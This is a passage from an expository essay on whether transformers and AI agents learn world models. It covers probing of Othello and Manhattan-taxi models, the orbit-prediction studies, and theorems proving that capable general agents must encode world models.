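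GPT-4's poor score is compatible with a fairly good grasp of the puzzle and some random errors, because disagreeing on even one statement out of five counted as a failure. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 85% of the time and its errors are random. Its two answers about a statement agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, so they agree on all five statements only 0.745⁵ ≈ 23% of the time. GPT-4 also dates from 2023 and is far behind today's models.

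### Reading a board out of a network

Researchers use a probe to find out what location a taxi model represents internally. A probe is a small separate program that learns to guess a fact from the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes its input. Kenneth Li and his colleagues popularized the method with their Othello model, which was never shown a board. They ran the model on many games, saved its activations after each move, and trained the probe to guess the contents of every square from them. Then they tested the probe on games it hadn't seen. Beckmann and Queloz compare a probe's success to finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game in progress.

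It is hard to decide how complex a probe should be. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, identified squares as black, white or empty with 76 to 79% accuracy, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). A more flexible probe reached 88 to 98%, but it might have computed the board itself instead of finding it in the model, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

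Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of this doubt by using the weighted sum to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, which gave the right answer. This coding presumably suits the model because it always predicts a move for the player whose turn it is, so it matters whether a disc belongs to that player.

*How High Is 0.6?* reports that the linear probe is 99% accurate with this coding. That figure needs a baseline, because some squares are easy to guess. Someone who recorded where each disc was placed but ignored later flips would get many squares right. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the activations must include the effects of flips. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that all had learned similar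 features of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that even a single-layer network can learn a board that a linear probe can read.

A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. The Othello researchers showed that their model used its internal board by editing the board and finding that the model's moves changed. Vafa and colleagues did not run such an experiment on the taxi models. Their probes read the taxi's location correctly more than 90% of the time, even in models whose outputs did little to distinguish two locations by the routes possible from each.

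The researchers applied their measures to two of Li's Othello models, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games of random legal moves. Both models played entirely legal games when they chose every move. The synthetic model treated different openings that led to the same board alike in 98% of cases and recognised every difference between boards. The championship model scored 0% and 27% on the same two measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the synthetic model's games remained legal, but only 5% of the championship model's did.

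The 0% is a little unfair to the championship model, which learned to predict what good players do. A legal but foolish move can easily fall below the 1% cut-off. Two openings that lead to the same board may also reveal different things about the players. This objection doesn't apply to the result with random moves, because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on who is playing. Strong players seldom make terrible moves, so the championship model had few chances to learn what the board looks like after one.

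### A good map and a lost driver

The random-walk model's impossible streets could come from a bad internal map, or from a good one on which the model loses track of its position. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the model's activations to find out which. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection to get its characteristic pattern. On new rides, these patterns correctly identified 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times out of ten. A probe also predicted from the activations, with 89% accuracy, which intersection each legal turn would lead to.

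To test whether the model used this map, the researchers changed its internal representation of the taxi's location without changing the route. For example, a taxi one block west of its destination should go east. The researchers replaced the pattern for that intersection with the pattern for the one just south of the destination, from which the taxi should go north. In 200 such tests, the model took the correct turn for the substituted location 93% of the time, and it never took that turn without the edit.

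Beckmann and colleagues also found that the model's activations represent the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the model still made legal turns but reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Knowing the streets and heading the right way therefore depend on separate mechanisms, and a model can have one without the other.

The model failed mainly because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can be stronger. This tends to happen late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away. Such points made up 0.1% of positions on rides like those in training and 5.4% in the test, but 57% of the rides that left the streets did so at one of these points. Strengthening the signal for the true position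 after every turn raised the share of test rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%.

The compression measure gave a partly wrong picture of the problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from that test and found that the model's activations correctly indicated the shared intersection at the end of every route, even in the 94 pairs that failed. The model lost track of its location later, on the long continuations.

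The original conclusion still holds for the models trained on shortest paths. The same method reliably identified only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Vafa's probes had predicted location from those models with over 90% accuracy, so a high probe score doesn't guarantee an orderly map. The results probably differ because a trained probe can combine any useful information, while the averaging method requires one consistent pattern per intersection.

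One of these models is known to have a good map and the other is known to lack one, and both were tested on the same task. Nobody has such a comparison for booking agents. On ordinary trips, each model produced valid routes 99% of the time, so a valid route has a likelihood ratio of 1, and an observer who started at 50% on whether a model had a good map would stay there. With detours at 10% of turns, the model with the good map succeeded 100% of the time and the other 8%. A single valid route then has a ratio of about 12 and raises the observer's estimate to 93%. The exact numbers are specific to two small models of Manhattan, but the contrast between the tests is about as large as it could be.

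Some of the random-walk model's weakness also came from too little training. Vafa and colleagues had trained it on one pass through the data. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, used six passes, and the model completed 85% of trips with random detours at 75% of turns, compared with 74% of such trips in the original study. Another model, which they trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, completed 95%, and the map drawn from its routes had only scattered, mostly local errors. On the shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a model handles detours better when it learns to predict several turns at once, though only for detours at 1% of turns.

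### Planets that move correctly under no known law

Astronomers once had their own version of this problem. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very well without explaining them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between any two bodies,

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton.

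They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a model on the planets' positions, recorded either weekly or every six months. Its predictions for new solar systems were excellent. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

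To find out what the model had learned, they invented the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in gaps in one way and not another when it has few examples. Unlike the probes used on Othello, this one doesn't read activations. It gives the model small new tasks and observes how it generalises. The simplest version involves a walker on a line of five positions, who starts at position 1. The model has already learned to predict lists of steps (left, right or stay). The test then goes as follows:

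1. The researchers label each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random.
2. They fine-tune the model, meaning they train it a little further, on 100 examples in which a list of steps comes with the label of the position where it ends.
3. They ask for the labels of new lists.
4. They start again from the original model with new random labels, 100 times in all.

"Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2. A model that relies on positions should give both lists the same label in every round, and should often give different labels to lists that end at different positions. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating lists with the same end position alike and 0.68 for distinguishing lists with different end positions.

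On Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, no better than an untrained network with the same architecture. But the trained network was right 96% of the time about whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for the untrained one. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe seems to have missed.

The researchers found that models tend to treat boards alike if they allow the same next moves. They took this as a sign that the models use a coarse substitute for the real board. Beckmann and colleagues saw the same grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. That model could still tell the intersections apart, though. They think the grouping helps because if the model confuses two similar intersections, it will usually still choose a legal turn.

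For the orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100 small tasks that depended only on this state. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also tested gravity directly. After fine-tuning on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. Next they fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and ran its predictions through symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, one of which was

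F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula does not include distance. For comparison, the researchers used a very simple program that had access to the true state and based each answer on the two most similar examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times.

A formula search always returns some formula, so the strange results don't mean that the transformer followed a strange law. Its predictions may have been too poor for any sensible formula to fit.

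General language models did badly too. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other 440. The prompt mentioned the sun at the origin but didn't say that the numbers were forces. In their sample prompt, the planet's squared distance from the sun falls from about 728 near the start to about 657 at the end, so under Newton's inverse-square law the force should rise by about 11%. Most of the models' answers were far from the true values.

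The training data for these three models certainly included Newton's law, but the models failed to recognise that it applied to an unlabelled column of numbers. They therefore failed to use what they knew, and the working definition of understanding also requires using knowledge. The trial was small, though, with only five solar systems, and it tested models from 2025. A current model might well spot the pattern.

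### What the orbit model had learned

Two groups have since challenged the orbit study, for different reasons. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way it represented positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label. The model therefore started training with no information about which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud of points. A model that can't measure distances reliably is very unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

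They then trained small models on exact coordinates, with some noise added so that the models learned to recover from errors. The models learned different things depending on how many earlier positions they received. With 100 positions, their activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only the last two positions, the activations encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method, since they give the planet's location and velocity.

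The ellipse-fitting model also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because small errors disturb a fitted curve less than they disturb a force calculation. So anyone who chose between the two models by how accurately they predicted would have picked the one that doesn't compute forces.

For an undisturbed planet, the ellipse is a perfectly good world model. Its limits appear when something changes from outside. Take a planet on a circular orbit, whose speed v satisfies v² = GM/r, where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. Suppose the sun suddenly lost half its mass. The speed needed to escape from a sun of mass M/2 satisfies

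v² = 2G(M/2)/r = GM/r

That is exactly the speed the planet already has, so it would leave and never return. A model that continued the old curve would predict that the planet keeps circling. Liu and colleagues suspect that force-based models would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this. Their own force model would also fail here, because the sun had the same mass in all its training data.

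Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning destroys the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe. The probe's readings had a correlation above 0.90 with the inverse-square law, even for systems outside the range of the training data. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. The network had discarded speed and distance and relied instead on the masses, which stay constant along an orbit. This fits the strange formulas well, since three of the five contain only a mass.

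The two replies partly conflict. If the model represented position as imprecisely as Liu and colleagues say, the force should be harder to read. Internò and colleagues also show only that the information was in the model. People adapt trained models to new tasks by fine-tuning them, so the physics is of little use if it disappears during fine-tuning. The original study's title asks what a model has found, and Internò and colleagues have a good case on that question. But the study's results still show that the model didn't apply what it had found to a closely related task.

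### Partial maps and random turns

These are all small models trained on narrow data. A general language model is trained on street guides and physics textbooks as well as lists of moves, so a taxi model's failure is weak evidence about whether a general model has a map of Manhattan. The taxi models do show that a model can predict the next step almost perfectly without having a good map.

People's maps are partial too, and many who get around their city every day couldn't draw it correctly. But when they find a street closed, they can look at the signs and buildings. The taxi model has only its list of turns, and a blindfolded passenger who had to keep track of sixty turns would probably get lost too. A booking agent is better off because it can look up the reservation again at any time. If it knows the refund rules but has forgotten which ticket the customer now holds, one read call solves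 the problem, but rereading the record won't help if it never learned how a cancellation affects the rest of the trip.

The kind of training data seems to matter most. The random-walk model learned a better map than the model trained on noisy shortest paths, although the two were the same size and the random-walk model processed less data. This suggests that the quantity of data doesn't explain the difference. The random-walk model went through its 4.7 billion items once, while the other model went through its 1.7 billion items five times, about 8.4 billion in all.

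Random turns are informative for the same reason that randomly assigned fares would be in the missed-connection records. A driver who always takes the best road never learns where the others lead. Recordings of expert booking clerks would have the same gap as championship Othello games. Good clerks seldom pay for an upgrade before checking that the new flight has a seat, so the recordings would rarely show a customer stranded by that mistake. An agent could see the results of such mistakes by making them at a simulated booking desk, provided that the simulation charges for the upgrade even when the new flight is full.

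## A proof that broad enough success requires a world model

The taxi and orbit studies tested particular models, but a mathematical proof can cover every agent that meets its conditions, including agents nobody has built. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate world model. They also proved that a tester could work out this model from the agent's choices alone.

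Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind were responding to an old dispute. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because a robot can keep checking the world directly. Developers have since trained agents to handle many tasks without giving them an explicit model. Any such agent that meets the theorem's conditions has learned a model anyway.

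### An older theorem that proved less

People often support the same conclusion by citing a theorem from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

The proof supports a weaker claim than the title. Richens and colleagues explain that it makes several strong assumptions and concludes that a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed set of responses as a model, so even a regulator that responds to every state in the same way would count as having one. That would include the agent that sent only empty replies at the simulated airline desk.

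Others have reached similar conclusions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in real settings. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that the proof covers only limited cases and offers a version based on how much a regulator simplifies what the system does. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) contains a reworked proof that one can always interpret a good regulator as having a model of its environment. But other interpretations are possible, and the model doesn't have to match the true environment.

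### What the 2025 theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues assume an environment that meets four conditions:

- It has a limited number of states and actions.
- The agent can see the whole state.
- The probabilities in it never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.

Real travel violates most of these assumptions. Fares change, an onward ticket may be in a mailbox that the agent hasn't opened, and nobody can return to the morning of 12 March after missing a flight. A simulated travel desk that restarts after each conversation comes much closer to meeting them.

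A goal is a list of steps that the agent must complete in order, such as putting a seat on hold, paying, and having the airline issue the ticket. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The number n is the largest number of steps in any goal the agent can handle. A step such as "eventually reach an engineer" counts once, however many actions it takes.

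The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal of up to n steps.

### How accurate the model has to be

The model consists of an estimate P̂ for each transition probability P, the chance that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's choices determine estimates whose errors satisfy

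|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, this gives:

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 51 | 0.11 |
| 501 | 0.03 |

The first row doesn't constrain the estimate, since any guess is within 0.5 of the true value. With 501 steps, the estimate has to lie between about 0.47 and 0.53.

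Long goals matter more than a low failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on every goal of up to 501 steps has a largest error of 0.10, about the same as the much more reliable agent at 51 steps.

The bound is less useful for rare events. Suppose a payment tool charges customers twice on 1% of payments. With δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound allows an error of about 0.02, so the chance of a double charge could be zero in the agent's model. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned about a rare but expensive mistake.

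### Reading the model from either-or choices

In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose a simulated payment tool issues a ticket on 70% of attempts and hangs on the rest, and the tester wants to work out that rate from the agent's choices alone. The tester asks the agent to attempt ten payments, returning to an unpaid booking after each one. Before it starts, the agent must press one of two buttons. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the tool issues at most k tickets, or if it pressed the right button and the tool issues more than k.

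The buttons don't affect the payments, and the agent can't influence how many succeed. All it can do is choose the more probable outcome. The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Set k to 0. More than zero tickets is almost certain, so a good agent presses the right button.
2. Raise k by one and offer the choice again, up to k = 10.
3. Note the first k at which the agent presses the left button.

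At k = 6, the left button wins 35% of the time and the right button 65%. At k = 7, the left button wins 62% of the time and the right button 38%. The best possible agent therefore switches to the left button at 7, which gives an estimate of 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The tester gets the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

The switching point is less certain for a less reliable agent. With δ = 0.5, the agent may press either button at k = 6 and k = 7, because even the worse button wins more than half as often as the better one. At k = 8 the left button wins 85% of the time, so the agent has to press it. The first left press can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8. More attempts reduce this uncertainty relative to the number of attempts. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the button press adds one, so a goal with ten attempts has 21 steps.

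The same example shows why long goals expose a slightly wrong model. Suppose an agent's model puts the tool's success rate at 60% instead of 70%:

| Payments attempted | Button the agent presses | Chance that it achieves the goal | Chance with the other button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 0 tickets | 70% | 30% |
| 10 | At most 6 tickets | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | At most 60 tickets | 2% | 98% |

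A model that is wrong by ten percentage points does no harm with one payment, but makes the agent fail almost every time with a hundred.

For each transition probability, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are values of k, so the agent doesn't need to succeed at every possible goal.

### An experiment with agents that broke the rules

Richens and colleagues tried the extraction in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any one state. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Then they extracted a model from each agent's choices, using goals of up to 600 steps.

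All the agents broke the theorem's main condition, because each failed completely on some goals. The theorem therefore guaranteed nothing about them. The extraction still worked, with these average errors:

| Steps of training | Goals of up to 10 steps | Up to 50 steps | Up to 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

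When an action has five possible results, their probabilities average 0.2, so an error of 0.031 is fairly small, while an error of 0.155 is nearly as large as the average probability. Longer goals barely reduced the error for the least-trained agents, presumably because the procedure was already recovering the agents' own models, which were wrong.

The researchers had built the agents in the experiment to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The extraction procedure used only the agents' choices, so its success shows that it can find an existing model from behavior alone. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would develop a model without being designed to learn one. The paper relies on the proof for that claim.

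A later theorem helps to explain why the procedure tolerated total failures. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well only on average over the tester's bets, not on every goal. This is closer to what benchmarks measure, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Longer goals can make the error as small as one likes in the original theorem, whereas in Nayebi's version, the upper bound on average error for an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible on average never drops below about 0.05, however long the goals.

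### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that when an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, we cannot infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its choices, even if it makes the best possible choice for every one-step goal.

Suppose an agent wants to get a ticket on its next step, can pay by card or by bank transfer, and picks the card. That choice is optimal if cards work 90% of the time and transfers 60%, if the figures are 20% and 10%, or if both work equally often. The agent only needs to know which option is at least as good as the other, and a fixed list of preferences is enough for that. Perfect success on one-step goals is therefore no evidence for or against the agent containing a model of these probabilities.

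The main theorem requires varied goals as well as long ones, so it doesn't cover an agent that books only one kind of trip, even though each booking takes several steps. The agent has learned to select a flight, pay and confirm, but it pursues the same goal every time. It could do this perfectly for a million travellers without containing any information about refunds or suitcases.

Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between situations when none of its goals depend on the difference. If every traveller flies direct with hand luggage, no goal depends on when a second airline stops accepting suitcases. A tester who wanted to require that knowledge would need goals in which the deadline affects the best choice. For example, the agent could have to get a traveller to Madeira on either two cheap tickets with a short connection or one more expensive ticket,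 with luggage and landing times that vary.

The theorem establishes the pass rate for agents that don't encode an accurate world model, which ordinary benchmarks don't do. That rate is zero, because such agents cannot succeed across the full range of goals. A confirmed pass would therefore show that the agent encodes an accurate model, whatever the observer believed beforehand.

Such a pass is hard to confirm. Even the small environment in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with its own series of bets. Testers of a booking agent could try only a sample, and would have to argue that the agent would do equally well on the rest.

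### A model in the policy and a model in use

Richens and colleagues proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they don't claim that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment.

A shop's price list can encode an exchange rate that the cashier reading out the prices may never have thought about. If the list gives every price in pounds and euros, a customer can work out the rate by dividing one price by the other. In the same way, a tester can calculate the payment tool's success rate from where an agent switches buttons, even if the agent stores a separate answer for each bet. A lookup table like Block's would also encode a model, provided its answers to the bets were good enough.

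The working definition of understanding also requires the agent to use what it can tell about consequences when it chooses. An agent that bases its choices on a single estimate of the payment tool's reliability should change many of them at once if that estimate changes. If a tester tells it that the tool now works only 40% of the time, it should switch buttons at lower values of k, allow more time for paying, and perhaps prefer an airline with a different payment page. An agent that stores a separate answer for each choice would have to learn each of these changes separately.

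Researchers can also test whether a model uses its internal record by editing that record, as they did with the Othello and taxi models. Richens and colleagues warn that treating such edits as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit comes close to assuming a causal model from the start. This objection seems too strong for those two cases, because the researchers predicted particular changes in the moves and turns, and the edits could easily have produced no change or nonsense.

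The extraction procedure can also return poor estimates when an agent has an accurate model but plans badly and so makes poor bets. Failing the bets therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks the relevant knowledge, just as a chimpanzee's failure with an awkward rake didn't prove that it knew nothing about holes.

### Changed environments require causal knowledge

If the payment tool becomes less reliable and the agent is told so, its environment has changed but its goal has not. An earlier theorem, from Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), covers this kind of test. It applies to an agent that observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a score. Somebody then changes part of the environment from outside and tells the agent what changed, and the agent has to choose well without practice in the new conditions.

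Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent makes the best possible decision after every change of this kind, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its score. This includes causal links between facts that the agent never observes. The proof works for almost all environments, except those where the numbers happen to cancel out exactly. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decisions, its causal model is approximate and may lack some weak links. They also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

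The paper's example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to learn how the symptoms now relate to the diseases. To keep making good decisions, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how each disease affects the symptoms.

In a passage headed "No competence without understanding", Richens and Everitt argue that robust control always involves understanding, in the sense of a learned causal model. Despite the heading, this is compatible with Dennett's competence without comprehension. A cuckoo chick that pushes eggs out of the nest is competent only while pushing helps. If someone rearranged the nest so that pushing left it with less food, it would presumably push anyway. The theorem doesn't cover the chick, because it applies only to agents that would cope with every such rearrangement.

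That condition is very demanding, because the agent must handle changes to all the relevant variables, which few people could do in their own jobs. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and forecasts. This excludes bookings, which change which seats are left and how much money is in the account. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this second restriction. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan did so in 2025 for sequences of decisions.

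### Why new goals require less

An agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve new goals in an unchanged environment than to cope with changes to the environment. Suppose a departure board shows "delayed" whenever a plane is late. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows how often the two occur together and what each of its own actions leads to. It doesn't need to know whether the late plane causes the message or the message causes the delay, because the probabilities are the same either way.

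The causal direction matters when someone changes the board directly. If a technician sets it to "on time" by mistake, an agent that has the direction right still expects a late plane, while one that has it backwards sends the traveller to the gate too early. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to show that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

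The model required for success at new goals still has some causal content, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions. Nayebi proved that the model approximates P(next state | state, do(action)), provided that choosing an action counts as an outside intervention on the environment. In Pearl's terms, this is knowledge of doing as well as seeing, but it doesn't extend to questions about what would have happened instead.

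Suppose card payments and bank transfers each work 70% of the time, and an agent pays by card and the payment fails. The chance that a transfer would have worked instead is 70% if the two methods fail independently, but zero if both depend on a server that is down at random for 30% of attempts. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent could place every bet perfectly without being able to tell them apart.

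The theorems therefore support only part of the working definition. They cover what would follow from each action the agent could take now, which is what it needs to know to choose one. They don't cover later questions about what would have happened if it had chosen differently, such as whether a traveller lost her seat because of the agent's choice of payment method.

### Random choices and hidden facts

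Richens and colleagues had assumed an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, which language models often don't do. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons achieves at least half of the best possible success rate on every bet, even though its choices reveal nothing about a world model.

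Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work for agents without randomness. The original goals combine a huge number of possible sequences of successes and failures, while each new bet offers only two. For the payment tool, the agent could choose between three tickets in a row and a single failure. If the success rate is 0.7, the probability is 0.343 for three tickets in a row and 0.3 for a single failure, so the agent should bet on the tickets. The probability of four tickets in a row is only 0.240, so if offered four instead of three, it should bet on the failure. These two choices show that the success rate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

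Another extension removes the requirement that the agent can see the whole state. Once the agent in Cifuentes's proof has placed its bet, it can achieve the best possible success rate by acting at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know which outcome is more probable, but not how to navigate its environment. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell.

The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the actual state of the world. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent may be optimal without any model of the hidden state. For example, "hold a valid ticket" refers to the actual state, while "receive the word 'confirmed'" refers only to an observation. Developers who reward an agent for the confirmation message give it no reason to learn whether the ticket is valid.

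Agents also need memory to handle hidden facts. Yamin and colleagues studied agents that must work out from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose two airlines use identical booking screens, but only one refunds cancelled tickets. When the agent reaches the cancel button, it sees the same screen in both cases but should act differently. Yamin and colleagues proved that if an agent does nearly as well as possible in both environments, its memory at that point must differ between them. The difference could be as little as a label for the airline. Using the memory to recover a model of what each action does requires further assumptions about what the memory contains.

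### Certifying a model piece by piece

No real agent does well at everything, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved a strong version of this for agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is perfect, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every length, because small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99% as well as the best agent on one step does less than 1% as well on a goal that repeats the step 500 times.

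Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They give the agent bets that depend only on the chosen transition probability and check whether its choices are consistent with a low failure rate on those bets. If they are, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 0.04 at n = 51, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. At n = 501, both bounds are about 0.03. The new bound is therefore most useful for shorter goals, which are also the ones testers can realistically try.

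This approach suits booking agents, because a few steps decide most of the outcome. Lu and colleagues give the examples of logging in to a website, choosing the right version of a product and submitting the checkout form. Testers could certify an agent's model of payments and cancellations without testing whether it knows how the seat map works. But the procedure needs the true probability as an input, so testers can use it only where they already know that probability, such as in a simulation they built.

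Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for limited sets of tasks in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. An affordance is an action that reliably does what the agent intends in a given state, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. They showed that an agent that plans well with a certain set of such actions must encode a model of those actions, but need not model any others. An agent that is good at booking one-way economy tickets in many combinations would need a model of the steps involved, but might have no model of what happens when a customer cancels.

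The theorem also holds even if the agent fails badly at some tasks. Suppose n = 50 and the agent falls more than ten percentage points short of the best possible success rate on at most 5% of tasks. Then the chance that an estimate is wrong by more than 0.18 is below 3%.

That calculation assumes that failing one task doesn't make the agent more likely to fail another. This is wrong when failures come from shortcuts or gaps in knowledge. An agent that has never learned how refunds work will tend to fail all the refund tasks, but if those make up only 3% of the test, it will still meet the 5% condition.

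## Agents asked to predict what their actions will do

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a system that can't predict the results of its actions shouldn't be called an agent. In 2022 he gave the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller predicts that being at the airport will let her catch a plane, that a taxi will get her to the airport, and so on down to standing up from her chair, without planning every muscle movement. LeCun accepts that language models are useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. After 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to build an alternative. His new company, AMI, works on world models meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does, and has raised a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

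Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the related objection in a 2025 interview that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. On this view, an agent might write "you can still cancel for free" because people write that after a booking, whether or not it is true of this one. But people also write a lot about what happened to them, so a model could learn much about consequences by learning what people say.

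Both objections are testable. If they are right, language models should be poor at next-state prediction, which means stating before an action what the environment will return or become as a result. If prediction is as important as LeCun thinks, agents that predict better should also act better.

### How well language models predict the next reply

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven general models could predict replies in five text environments, including one where an agent does household chores by typing commands, one where it carries out simple science experiments, and one where it shops online. The model receives the earlier commands and replies, plus the next command, and must predict the reply and whether the task is now complete. Its answer counts as correct only if it matches the real one exactly.

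| Predictor | Household | Science | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 46% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real outcomes | 99.9% | 98.6% | 79% |

Li and colleagues write that results for the shop level off around the mid-50s, but their figures show this only for Claude. The other six models reached 62 to 66% with three examples.

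GPT-5's 13% is odd because GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the seven models on the science tasks, at 68%. Its jump to 49% with three examples suggests that it knew more about the outcomes than its exact-match score indicated, since three examples can't teach a model much science but can show it how the environment words its replies.

The shop is also hard to predict because its search results depend on what it stocks. Li and colleagues had agents shop in a simulation generated by the trained model, then replayed the same actions in the real shop. GPT-4o's success rate in the replay was only 56% of its normal rate, but it rose to nearly 100% of normal when the simulation began with real search results. The model could evidently predict how the shop worked, but not what it stocked. A booking agent can likewise find out which flights exist by searching, but it needs to know before it pays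 for the €96 ticket that paying will make it expensive to cancel.

An agent often doesn't need to predict the whole next screen, because a click may change only a few words on a page of thousands. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such predictors, describes several systems that predict only what changes. It also calls many current agents "largely reactive", meaning that they act on what they see without an explicit model of what will follow.

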